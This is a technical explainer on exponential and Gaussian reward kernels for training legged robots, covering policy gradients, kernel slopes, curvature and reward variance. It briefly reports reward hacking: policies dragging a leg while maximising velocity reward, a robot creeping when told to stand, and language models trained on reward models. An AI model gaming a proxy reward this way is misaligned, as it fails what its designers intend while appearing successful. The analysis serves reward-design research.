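# Exponential reward shaping in reinforcement learning: its effect on learning gradients and the ways it misleads agents

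## Rewards, shaping terms and exponential terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer writes the formula for that number. A formula that gives a reward only when the task is complete often leaves an untrained program with nothing to learn from, so designers add shaping terms, which are extra rewards for progress along the way. Many of these terms are exponential. They convert an error, such as the gap between a robot's actual and target speeds, into a reward that equals 1 at zero error and falls smoothly towards 0 as the error grows. The shape of that curve affects how fast the program learns and sometimes which behaviour it learns.

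### A robot that must walk at a commanded speed

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a four-legged robot named ANYmal in a physics simulator. An operator sends it a command, such as 1 metre per second forwards, and the robot should walk at that speed.

The *agent* is the program that controls the robot. Fifty times a second it reads the *state*, which consists of the positions and velocities of the joints, the velocity of the body, the height of the ground nearby and the current command. It then picks an *action*, which here is a target position for every joint. It picks according to its *policy*, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In practice the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its parameters, θ. After each action the simulator computes a *reward* r.

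One reward covers a fiftieth of a second, and a stride takes much longer than that. The agent's training therefore aims at the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount* γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward one second away (50 steps) is multiplied by 0.61, and a reward four seconds away by 0.13. A robot that earned a reward of 1 at every step for a very long time would have a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

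### From returns to a better policy

Most legged robots learn by some version of the *policy gradient*, an estimate of the direction in which to change θ so that the expected return J rises:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The factor ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The factor A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in the same situation:

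A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows that policy. (The exact policy gradient for a discounted return has a further factor γᵗ, which practical algorithms usually drop.) Suppose the robot's expected return from some state is 40, and pushing harder with its hind legs would raise it to 43. The push has an advantage of +3, so the update makes it more likely. An action with an expected return of 38 would have an advantage of −2, and the update would make it less likely.

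The reward formula affects this calculation only through A. If every action leads to the same return, every advantage is zero, and so is the policy gradient.

*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, a survey by Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small, as particularly popular in the field. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* also uses PPO. Its 4,096 simulated robots take 24 actions each, the algorithm updates the policy from those 98,304 samples, and the cycle repeats 1,500 times in under 20 minutes. That comes to about 147 million actions, or 34 days of walking for a single robot. With this many samples, training can still work if the reward wastes some of them.

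### Why a success reward teaches slowly

The most faithful reward for the walking robot might be 1 at the end of any ten-second stretch in which its speed stayed within 0.05 m/s of the commanded speed, and 0 at all other times. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*.

An untrained policy moves the joints at random, and the robot falls over with a return of 0. On another attempt it takes three decent steps before falling, and the return is again 0. The estimated advantages are all zero, so the policy gradient is also zero and the policy learns nothing from the three decent steps. If random movement succeeds once in a million episodes, the agent needs a million episodes on average to see its first reward. Even that reward is a weak learning signal, because it comes after 500 actions with no indication of which ones mattered, and at γ = 0.99, discounting back to the first action shrinks it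 to less than 1% of its value.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023) compared several rewards for a two-legged walker, with 15 training runs for each. Rewards with a term for forward velocity, or with a term derived from a symbolic description of the gait, came close to their best values after about 200,000 steps. The sparse reward still worked on this small problem, but it converged more slowly and varied more between runs. On harder tasks, researchers tend to supplement it. For example, one baseline in *APEX* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that climb onto high platforms, combines a success-only reward with RND, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

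A shaping term makes the return differ between a bad attempt and a slightly less bad one. In the classical arrangement, described by Bahrpeyma (2026) in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the designer keeps the task reward, adds an auxiliary signal to it, and still judges the agent by the original objective. Work on legged locomotion mostly departs from this. The walking robot in *Learning to Walk in Minutes* has no success reward. Its reward is a sum of nine terms, and the two that reward matching the commanded velocity and turning rate stand in for success. Ha and colleagues use "manual reward shaping" for the whole job of writing such terms and tuning their weights, and engineers generally use "shaping" just as loosely. This loose usage obscures the fact that once the original reward is gone, nothing in the training run measures success directly.

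### The two standard kernels

A *kernel*, in this context, is the function that turns an error into a bounded reward. Let e be the size of the error, here the difference in m/s between the commanded and the actual velocity. Two kernels dominate:

- the exponential kernel, exp(−e/σ)
- the Gaussian kernel, exp(−e²/σ²)

The constant σ is the *width*. It has the same units as the error, and at e = σ both kernels have fallen to 1/e-th of their peak (with e here the base of natural logarithms), or about 0.37. With σ = 0.5 m/s and a command of 1 m/s, the values are:

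| Speed of the robot | Error e | exp(−e/σ) | exp(−e²/σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.819 | 0.961 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| standing still | 1.0 m/s | 0.135 | 0.018 |

The Gaussian kernel penalizes small errors less and large errors more, which affects learning in both ranges. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* uses a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5, so the running example does too. A robot with a steady error of 0.5 m/s would receive a return of about 37 from this term, compared with 100 for perfect tracking.

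Such terms are now common. Ha and colleagues report that there is no general set of rules for choosing reward components, but that engineers commonly bound the terms to keep training stable, either by clipping them or by passing them through an exponential. They describe both kernels as "frequently employed" for tracking tasks. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) trains several commercial quadrupeds and humanoids with soft actor-critic rather than PPO, but still rewards velocity tracking with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.5. The velocity-tracking baseline in *APEX* uses the same kernel.

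Shaping terms also guide much of what an agent learns. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms. That paper keeps only the essential ones, with velocity tracking as the main term that drives walking.

### One symbol, several meanings

The name of an exponential reward term doesn't reliably indicate its formula, so anyone copying a width from a paper should check the formula first. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls exp(−x²/σ²) "Exponential" and exp(−|x|/σ) "Laplacian". *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) calls exp(−‖e‖/σ) a Gaussian kernel, although the error isn't squared. In *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, from the robot-training framework Isaac Lab, the comment on the velocity term reads "exponential kernel",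 while the code divides a squared error by a squared width.

The position of σ varies too. A common variant puts a squared error into the exponential form, which gives exp(−e²/σ), a Gaussian kernel whose width is √σ, not σ. The example code in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* uses this variant, though it is written as exp(−error/sigma), because the line above defines the error as a sum of squares. The library's default sigma is 0.25, so the width is 0.5 and the curve again matches the running example.

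The number 0.25 therefore appears in at least three different rewards:

| Formula | Where | True width | Reward at e = 0.1 | Reward at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−e²/0.25) | *Learning to Walk in Minutes*, LeggedGym-Ex | 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.368 |
| exp(−e/0.25) | *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* | 0.25 | 0.670 | 0.135 |
| exp(−e²/0.25²) | *FT-WBC* | 0.25 | 0.852 | 0.018 |

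At an error of 0.5 m/s, the largest of these rewards is twenty times the smallest. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) does not square the velocity error in its printed formula. *FT-WBC* (2026), which covers robots with legs and an arm, squares σ in the linear velocity term but not in the turning rate term. The difference may be deliberate or a notation error, so anyone reproducing the result would have to check the code.

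With this variant, readers can misjudge the width by more than a factor of two when the constant is small. *Around the World* (2026) trains a 270-gram quadruped with exp(−e²/σ) and σ = 0.005. A width of 0.005 m/s would be far too strict. The true width is √0.005, or about 0.07 m/s, which is still only a seventh of the width in the running example.

### What the designer wants and what the formula pays

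The *intended objective* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not any formula measures it. The walking robot should move fast, but it should also stay upright, lift its feet and avoid straining its motors, on a physical machine as well as in simulation. The *proxy reward* is the number the simulator computes. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe the hope behind every such formula, that an agent which maximises the accumulated reward will also fulfil the designer's intentions. Maximising the proxy often fails to do this. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) credit hand-designed rewards with recent advances in robotics and games, but also call them hard to tune and frequently misaligned with the designer's intentions.

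*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy reward while failing the intended objective. The walking policies in *Learning to Walk in Minutes* showed a mild form of it. They always settled on a trot, but often dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low. A velocity kernel gives its maximum reward to a robot moving at exactly 1 m/s, even if it drags a leg. The researchers had to retune the weights of the reward terms before the policy met all their constraints and could run on the real robot. Reward hacking also affects language models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of how developers train these models to reason, devotes a section to reward hacking and its causes.

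### A wrong optimum and failed learning

A robot may stand still at the end of training for two different reasons, which a short calculation can distinguish. In this example, the reward is the Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5 minus effort penalties, which are 0.3 per step for a walking robot and zero for a standing one.

Suppose the commanded speed is a slow 0.25 m/s. A robot that stands still has an error of 0.25 and earns exp(−0.25) = 0.78 per step. A robot that walks at exactly the right speed earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. Standing still earns more, so an agent that stands still has learned correctly, and the problem is in the reward. This is a *wrong optimum*, meaning that the best policy under the proxy reward fails the intended objective. Longer training or a better algorithm would only make the robot stand still more reliably.

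Now let the command be 2 m/s. Perfect walking still earns 0.70, while standing still earns exp(−16), about 0.0000001. The best policy is to walk, as the designer intended. But early in training, an agent that shuffles forward at 0.1 m/s raises its tracking reward by less than a millionth, and the penalty for the effort is far larger. Every small change towards walking lowers the return, so the policy gradient leads back to standing still. This is *failed learning*, in which the best policy is the intended one but the agent does not reach it. A wider kernel, or practice at slower commands first, could help here.

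Comparing the returns of the intended and learned behaviours under the same reward shows whether learning failed or the optimum is wrong. Learning failed if the intended behaviour would score higher, and the optimum is wrong if it would score lower. Published reports do not always include enough information to make this comparison. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* reports that its method needed an extra reward for standing on one foot before Cassie, a two-legged robot, would walk, but it does not report whether walking was the best policy under the old reward.

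The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and some of them conflict. A wider kernel gives a beginner commanded to move at 2 m/s a usable gradient, but it also raises the reward for standing still when the commanded speed is 0.25 m/s. When a designer adds shaping terms to an existing task reward, potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot create a wrong optimum. The exponential terms used in legged locomotion, in their usual form, lack this guarantee.

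## Choosing the shape of the term

The walking robot needs a curve that converts its velocity error e into a reward. Besides the exponential and Gaussian kernels, designers use the plain negative squared error, the logistic kernel and the Cauchy kernel. All five curves peak at zero error. They differ in how much reward they give at larger errors, how steeply the reward falls there, and which way the curve bends.

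### Values and slopes

Let u = e/σ, the error in units of the width σ. The table uses σ = 0.5 m/s, as in the running example, and lists errors in m/s.

| Term | Formula | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative squared error | −u² | −0.04 | −1 | −4 | −16 |
| Exponential | exp(−u) | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| Gaussian | exp(−u²) | 0.961 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |
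| Logistic | 4/(exp(u) + 2 + exp(−u)) | 0.990 | 0.786 | 0.420 | 0.071 |
| Cauchy | 1/(1 + u²) | 0.962 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.059 |

The slopes matter more for learning than the values. A slope here is the reward lost per additional 1 m/s of error, so it also measures how much a slightly better attempt gains.

| Term | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 | Steepest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative squared error | 0.80 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 16.00 | no maximum |
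| Exponential | 1.64 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.037 | e = 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 0.000002 | e = 0.35 |
| Logistic | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.136 | e = 0.66 |
| Cauchy | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.055 | e = 0.29 |

The Gaussian slope is (2e/σ²)·exp(−e²/σ²). The first factor grows with the error and the second shrinks, and their product peaks at e = σ/√2, which is 0.35 m/s here. Beyond that point the slope falls quickly, and at an error of 2 m/s it is about a millionth of its peak.

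This is why the beginner agent that shuffles at 0.1 m/s under a command of 2 m/s learns nothing from the Gaussian kernel, which gives it only 0.0000004 more reward than standing still. The exponential kernel would give it 0.004 more and the Cauchy kernel 0.006 more, both enough to outweigh an effort penalty of 0.001 per step.

The order changes near the target. The exponential kernel keeps a slope of 2 down to zero error, while the other four curves are flat at the target. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that this flatness made a robot creep forward when it was commanded to stand still.

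These comparisons depend on what σ means in each formula. At e = σ, the exponential and Gaussian kernels have fallen to 0.37, but the Cauchy kernel is still at 0.5 and the logistic at 0.79. The logistic kernel looks strong at 2 m/s mainly because it is wider for the same σ. It is fairer to set each width so that the kernel equals 0.5 at an error of 0.5 m/s. The slopes at 2 m/s are then 0.087 for the exponential, 0.055 for the Cauchy, 0.012 for the logistic and 0.0002 for the Gaussian. With these widths, the Cauchy kernel is steeper than the exponential at errors between about 0.17 and 0.9 m/s, and again above about 3.4 m/s.

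Some software does this matching automatically. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, part of a library of simulated robot tasks, the designer sets the reward at a chosen distance and picks one of six shapes, including a Gaussian and one called "long_tail". Changing the shape leaves the reward at that distance unchanged, which makes a comparison of two shapes easier to interpret.

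### Large errors under a bounded reward

The negative squared error would be the best choice for an agent early in training if only the slope mattered, since its slope keeps growing with the error. But its penalty has no limit. Suppose a robot walks 99 steps with an error of 0.1 m/s, then stumbles and has an error of 3 m/s for one step. The 99 good steps add 3.96 to the total penalty and the stumble adds 36, so one step makes up 90% of the total. Under any of the four kernels, the stumble lowers the reward by at most 1, out of a possible total of 100.

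This protection matters in simulation, where a bad contact can throw a robot across the floor and produce a huge error that has little to do with the policy. A sum of penalties can also make falling early the outcome with the highest return, because a fall usually ends the episode and stops the penalties.

A bounded reward barely distinguishes between large errors. With a command of 2 m/s, a robot that stands still has an error of 2 m/s, and one that walks backwards at 1 m/s has an error of 3 m/s. Under the Gaussian kernel, both receive a reward of zero to six decimal places. Under the scaled squared error, they receive −16 and −36. If walking backwards is much worse than standing still, for example because people are behind the robot, the Gaussian reward doesn't reflect that difference.

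### When erratic behaviour earns more

The way the curve bends determines how the agent should treat risk. A curve is *convex* over a range if the straight line between any two of its points there lies above it, and *concave* if the line lies below. On a convex stretch, the average of the rewards for two different errors is larger than the reward for their average, so the agent earns more by mixing small and large errors than by making the average error every time.

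Take a robot with a steady error of 1 m/s and another that is perfect half the time and has an error of 2 m/s the other half. Then repeat the comparison closer to the target, with a steady 0.2 m/s against an even mix of 0 and 0.4 m/s. The average rewards, again with σ = 0.5 m/s, are:

| Term | Steady 0.2 | Mix of 0 and 0.4 | Steady 1 | Mix of 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative squared error | −0.16 | −0.32 | −4 | −8 |
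| Exponential | 0.670 | 0.725 | 0.135 | 0.509 |
| Gaussian | 0.852 | 0.764 | 0.018 | 0.500 |
| Logistic | 0.961 | 0.928 | 0.420 | 0.535 |
| Cauchy | 0.862 | 0.805 | 0.200 | 0.529 |

The negative squared error is concave everywhere, so the steady robot scores higher in both comparisons. The exponential kernel is convex at every positive error, so the erratic robot scores higher in both. The Gaussian, logistic and Cauchy kernels are concave near the target and become convex beyond their steepest point, so the steady robot scores higher near the target and the erratic robot scores higher far from it.

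Under the exponential kernel, an agent that is perfect half the time and arbitrarily bad otherwise earns at least 0.5 per step, as much as an agent with a steady error of 0.35 m/s. If the best steady policy the agent can reach has a larger error than that, the erratic policy is optimal.

A real robot can't change its speed by 2 m/s in a fiftieth of a second, so it can't alternate from one step to the next. It is more likely to mix behaviours across commands or terrains. Training maximises the average return over many episodes, so by the same arithmetic a policy might track the easy commands perfectly and fail to track the hard ones. There seems to be no published case of such erratic behaviour being traced to a kernel's curvature, so this failure remains a prediction.

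*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) treats the same property as an advantage. It describes PILCO, a method that learns a model of a machine from little data and uses it to predict a probability distribution over future states. Its cost is 1 minus a Gaussian kernel of the distance to the target. Far from the target, a wide distribution is more likely than a narrow one to reach the low-cost region, so PILCO favours actions with uncertain results and explores while it is still bad at the task. Near the target, it favours actions with predictable results, so it becomes more cautious as it improves.

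That argument holds for an agent that does improve, but not where large errors persist, as they would for commands that the robot is too weak to follow. Whether the gamble is harmful then depends on the intended objective. A robot arm that must fit a peg into a hole gains nothing from a near miss, so fitting it half the time is better than always missing by a centimetre. For a legged robot, an error of 2 m/s may mean a fall, so a steady error of 1 m/s is clearly preferable.

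### Measured comparisons

Few researchers have tested one shape against another. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained a quadruped named Raibo with three reward terms and a set of hard limits on matters such as joint angles and foot slippage. They first used a negative squared error for velocity tracking. The robot followed its commands less accurately than one trained with twelve reward terms and no limits, and they suspected the shape of the tracking term. They replaced it with what they call an exponential function and trained again:

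| Training | Velocity-command error | Torque |
|---|---|---|
| Limits, squared error | 0.498 | 24.8 |
| Limits, "exponential" | 0.367 | 29.5 |
| Twelve reward terms, "exponential" | 0.359 | 30.8 |

The error fell by 26%, which almost closed the gap. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a steeper gradient near zero, which makes the reward more sensitive to small errors. That would be true of exp(−e), but their printed formula is exp(−e²), a Gaussian kernel with a width of 1 m/s for the linear velocity. At equal weights, its slope of 2e·exp(−e²) is smaller than the squared error's slope of 2e at every error above zero.

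The steeper gradient must therefore come from the weights, which changed at the same time. The weight on tracking went from 10 to 200 and the weight on the torque penalty from 0.005 to 0.03, so tracking became 3.3 times as important relative to torque for small errors. Because the Gaussian flattens out, this advantage shrinks as the error grows and disappears at about 1.1 m/s. The robot tracked better with the new reward but also used 19% more torque, as one would expect from a heavier weight on tracking under either shape. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the shape was responsible for the better tracking. Training with the squared error and a tracking weight of about 33 would have been a useful control.

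The second comparison comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts with a large dataset of mostly mediocre behaviour and a single expert recording. A neural network maps each short stretch of movement to a point in an abstract space. The reward for a stretch depends on its distances d to the ten nearest expert points, through the logarithmic kernel −log(1 + d/σ). This kernel has no lower bound, but it falls very slowly as d grows.

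Qu and colleagues compared a logarithmic kernel with a Gaussian kernel on two simulated tasks, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. With the Gaussian kernel, the rewards for expert movements clustered near 1, and the rewards for mediocre movements were close to them. The logarithmic kernel spread the rewards out, and agents trained on them learned better and more steadily. The team reports these results in histograms and learning curves but gives no table of scores, so the size of the benefit is hard to state.

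They credit the logarithmic kernel's slow decay, which preserves differences between movements far from the expert's. But the rewards that bunch near 1 come from small distances, where the Gaussian is flat. With σ = 1, moving from a distance of 0.2 to 0.1 raises the Gaussian reward by 0.029 and the logarithmic one by 0.087. Like the exponential kernel, the logarithmic kernel has a pointed peak, with a slope of 1/σ at zero distance. An exponential kernel or a narrower Gaussian might have worked as well.

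They varied σ from 0.1 to 5 for the logarithmic kernel, and the walker's score stayed between 107.8 and 108.9, but they report no such sweep for the Gaussian. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a Gaussian that is too wide for its data, but weaker evidence for heavy tails.

### Stated reasons without a test

In *Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained Wukong-IV, a humanoid 1.4 metres tall. They argue that the Gaussian kernel helps precision near zero error but that its gradient becomes insignificant at large errors, where the Cauchy kernel still gives a usable one. The figures at an error of 2 m/s support this argument.

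Even so, they kept the Gaussian for tracking the commanded velocity, orientation and height, and used the Cauchy kernel for the gait, impacts, smooth movement and energy use. This division is sensible because the quantities in the second group may start very large in an untrained robot and don't need to reach exactly zero.

Their version of the Cauchy kernel has an additional exponent β:

C(x) = α / (1 + (x/σ)^(2β))

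Here α is the maximum reward, and β = 1 gives the ordinary Cauchy kernel. The reward at x = σ is half its maximum for any β, which makes σ easy to choose. A larger β makes the curve more rectangular, with almost no loss of reward below σ and a sharp drop around it. At half of σ, the kernel gives 80% of the maximum reward with β = 1 and 98% with β = 3.

Raising β makes the kernel more rectangular but flattens its tail. At four times σ, the slope with β = 3 is about 75 times smaller than with β = 1. Wang and colleagues chose the Cauchy kernel for its gradient far from the target, but they set β to 2 or 3 for impacts, changes in torque and energy use. This removes much of that gradient and makes those terms work more like soft tolerances.

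Their experiments compare six policies that differ in what they estimate from the robot's sensors, and don't test any of this. Their Gaussian constants are also hard to take literally. The formula divides the error by σ before squaring, and σ is 0.02 for velocity, so the reward would be effectively zero at 0.22 m/s, the typical error of the best policy in simulation. If the code divides the squared error by σ instead, the width is 0.14 m/s and the reward at that error is 8% of its maximum, which is more plausible.

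A different answer to the problem of large errors is to add a squared penalty to an exponential kernel. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, did this when they trained humanoids to copy recorded human movement. For each quantity they track, such as joint positions or the velocity of the torso, the reward is a weight times

5·exp(−x/10) − x²

where x is the error divided by the quantity's standard deviation over the recorded movement. The stated reason is to penalise large deviations.

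The constants make the exponential part very wide, so it falls almost linearly from 5 at x = 0 to only 4.5 at x = 1. It therefore gives a positive reward for being roughly right and has a slope of 0.5 at the target, where a squared error alone would be flat. The squared part is steeper beyond about x = 0.25, and the total turns negative at about x = 2.

The sum is also concave at every positive error, which removes the agent's incentive to gamble on a mix of small and large errors. A steady error of x = 1 earns 3.5, while an even mix of 0 and 2 earns 2.5 on average. With the exponential part alone, the mix would earn slightly more than the steady error.

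Adding the squared penalty means one large error can dominate again. Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by ending an episode when the torso strays too far from the recorded height or orientation. They also give a constant reward for each step survived, to discourage the robot from ending episodes early. They test the stages of training and the mixture of tasks, but not the form of this reward. For the later stage, in which the robot follows arbitrary velocity commands, they return to a plain Gaussian kernel.

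## How the reward's shape reaches the learning gradient

The slopes in the previous section measure how much more reward a slightly better attempt gets. PPO and most other policy-gradient methods try actions, record the reward for each, and make the higher-reward actions more likely. They don't differentiate the kernel, so they would run the same way if the designer hid the reward formula or if the reward jumped from 0 to 1 with no slope in between.

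The policy-gradient formula differentiates only the policy, and the rewards enter only as numbers inside the advantage A. Suppose the robot has a command of 2 m/s and makes two attempts, with errors of 1.9 and 2.1 m/s. The Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5 m/s gives them rewards of 0.0000005 and 0.00000002. The first attempt is better, but the size of the update depends on the difference between the rewards, so the policy barely changes. If a lucky third attempt had an error of 0.3 m/s, it would earn 0.70 and cause a large update, even though the kernel is still flat around an error of 2 m/s. The kernel's slope affects the update only through the reward differences between the attempts the agent happens to make.

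Some algorithms do follow a slope, the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to the action. One is the deterministic policy gradient, which Granados and Pacheco (2026) review in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*. Another is soft actor-critic, the algorithm in *Bridging the Gap*. In both, a second neural network, the critic, supplies Q. But the critic also learns from sampled rewards, so it can't recover a difference that the samples don't contain.

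### Exploration noise widens the kernel

How far apart the attempts lie depends on the randomness of the policy. To see the effect exactly, let the policy choose the velocity error directly, drawing e from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. (In this calculation s is the exploration noise, not a state.) The expected reward under the Gaussian kernel is the integral of exp(−e²/σ²) times the normal density. Completing the square splits the combined exponent into two parts:

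e²/σ² + (e − μ)²/(2s²) = (1/σ² + 1/(2s²)) · (e − m)² + μ²/(σ² + 2s²)

with m = μσ²/(σ² + 2s²). The first part integrates to a constant and the second doesn't depend on e, which leaves

E[r] = (1 + 2s²/σ²)^(−1/2) · exp(−μ²/(σ² + 2s²))

This is again a Gaussian kernel, now in the mean error μ. Its width has grown from σ to √(σ² + 2s²), and its peak has dropped. For σ = 0.5 m/s:

| Noise s | Effective width | Expected reward at μ = 0 | Slope at μ = 0.1 | Slope at μ = 2 |
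|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.000005 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At a mean error of 2 m/s, raising the noise from 0.1 to 1 m/s makes the slope about 19,000 times larger. With the noise at 1 m/s, about 6% of attempts land within 0.5 m/s of the target, where the reward is at least 0.37, and the agent learns from those. Near the target, the same increase in noise reduces the slope, from 0.69 to 0.03 at a mean error of 0.1 m/s. At the higher noise level, even a policy whose mean is exactly on target earns only a third of the maximum reward.

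Many algorithms learn s along with μ. By the formula, the expected reward at μ = 2 is highest when s is about 2 m/s, and at μ = 0 it is highest without noise. The agent therefore gains from more noise while it is far from the target and from less noise once it is close. A policy that starts with little noise can't easily learn to increase it, because the slope with respect to s is only 0.0000075 at μ = 2 and s = 0.1.

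The calculation is too optimistic for a real robot. A walking policy adds noise to the joints' target positions fifty times a second, and the body's inertia averages out much of it. Random joint movements are far more likely to knock the robot over than to bring it briefly to 2 m/s.

### What the smoothing changes

*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that a Gaussian policy smooths the action-value function Q, not just a reward kernel. In any state, the policy replaces Q(s, a) with an average of Q over nearby actions, a kind of smoothing that mathematicians call mollification. This average satisfies the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out in a solid, with the mean action as position and the noise variance as time. As the variance increases, narrow features of Q fade first, as small hot spots do in a solid.

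The smoothed objective is easier to climb, but its best action can differ from the original's. Suppose the reward has a peak of height 1 and width 0.1 at one action, and a peak of height 0.6 and width 1 at another action far away. Without noise, the narrow peak is better. With s = 0.2, the formula above gives an expected reward of 0.33 at the narrow peak and 0.58 at the broad one, so training favours the broad peak.

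Wang, Herbert and Gao tested the trade-off on a simulated one-legged robot that had to stand. They set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 or 5 and trained five times with each. Training worked well at 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005 and 5. Their reward was a negative quadratic cost with no kernel. The noise had to smooth roughness that came from the physics, since a tiny change to the policy could lead to a very different movement.

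Their second case is a two-propeller drone that must stay level. It flips over unless both propellers push equally hard, so the return has a very narrow spike at the best policy. When Wang, Herbert and Gao started training from that policy, the return collapsed after one round and never recovered. This would count as failed learning in the sense used above, because the intended behaviour still had the highest return. A different kernel wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the drone itself made the spike narrow.

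### Reward variance limits the gradient

For the Gaussian policy, a short inequality connects the learning signal to the spread of the sampled rewards:

|dE[r]/dμ| ≤ SD(r)/s

The size of the slope is at most SD(r)/s, where SD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own attempts. This is because the slope is the covariance of the reward with (e − μ)/s², which has standard deviation 1/s. At μ = 2 and s = 0.1, the limit is 0.000009 and the actual slope is 0.000005. At the same μ and s = 1, the limit is 0.18 and the slope is 0.10.

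Language models obey a similar limit. Here the state is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the reward is a score for the answer. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt x satisfies

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · κ · SD(r)^(2/3)

where V(x) is the expected reward, L is the length of the answer, and κ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. If SD(r) shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the limit shrinks by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula. A model whose answers are all equally bad gets as little signal as one whose answers are all equally good.

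The proof extends to PPO. Adam, the standard optimiser, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with nearly equal rewards still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, many prompts had poor average rewards that barely varied between answers. Reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to these prompts, and higher learning rates and extra randomness didn't help enough. The most promising remedy was to train the model on example answers first. On some datasets, reinforcement learning with examples for only 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

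A reward can therefore rank every answer correctly and still train a model poorly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward models, neural networks that score answers in place of human judges. They used one high-quality reward model as the ground truth and trained five others to imitate it, with varying success. They built a seventh by shrinking the gaps between the ground-truth scores while keeping their order, so it was perfectly accurate but its scores varied little. They then put all the scores on a common scale and used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

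The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the ground-truth reward more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Across the rewards tested, the increase in ground-truth reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance at the start of training and −0.28 with accuracy on answers from the model being trained. In the first couple of passes, one of the reward models worked better than training directly on the ground-truth reward. With longer training the order could change, because the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the reward models and could then fall through reward hacking.

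A saturated kernel resembles that seventh model. The Gaussian kernel correctly ranks an error of 1.9 m/s above one of 2.1 m/s, but the two rewards differ by less than a millionth. Razin and colleagues also proved that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained, because the same rewards can vary widely over one policy's answers and hardly at all over another's. Similarly, a kernel that suits a robot that already tracks its command to within 0.3 m/s may be useless to one that has just started training.

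### Which changes of scale cancel

If small differences between rewards are the problem, enlarging the rewards might help, depending on how the algorithm converts rewards into advantages.

Adding the same constant to the return of every attempt has no effect on the expected gradient. The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so E[∇ log π(a|s)] = 0, and a constant times zero is still zero. For the same reason, an algorithm can subtract a *baseline*, such as the policy's average return, which makes the estimated gradient less noisy without changing its expected direction. (A constant added at every step is a different matter when episodes can end early, because then longer episodes collect more of it.)

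Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the gradient by 10 and the reward variance by 100. If the algorithm then divides the advantages by their standard deviation, the factor cancels. PPO implementations for robots commonly do this division over a large batch. The division leaves the saturated attempts as insignificant as before, since they share the batch with attempts that earned much more.

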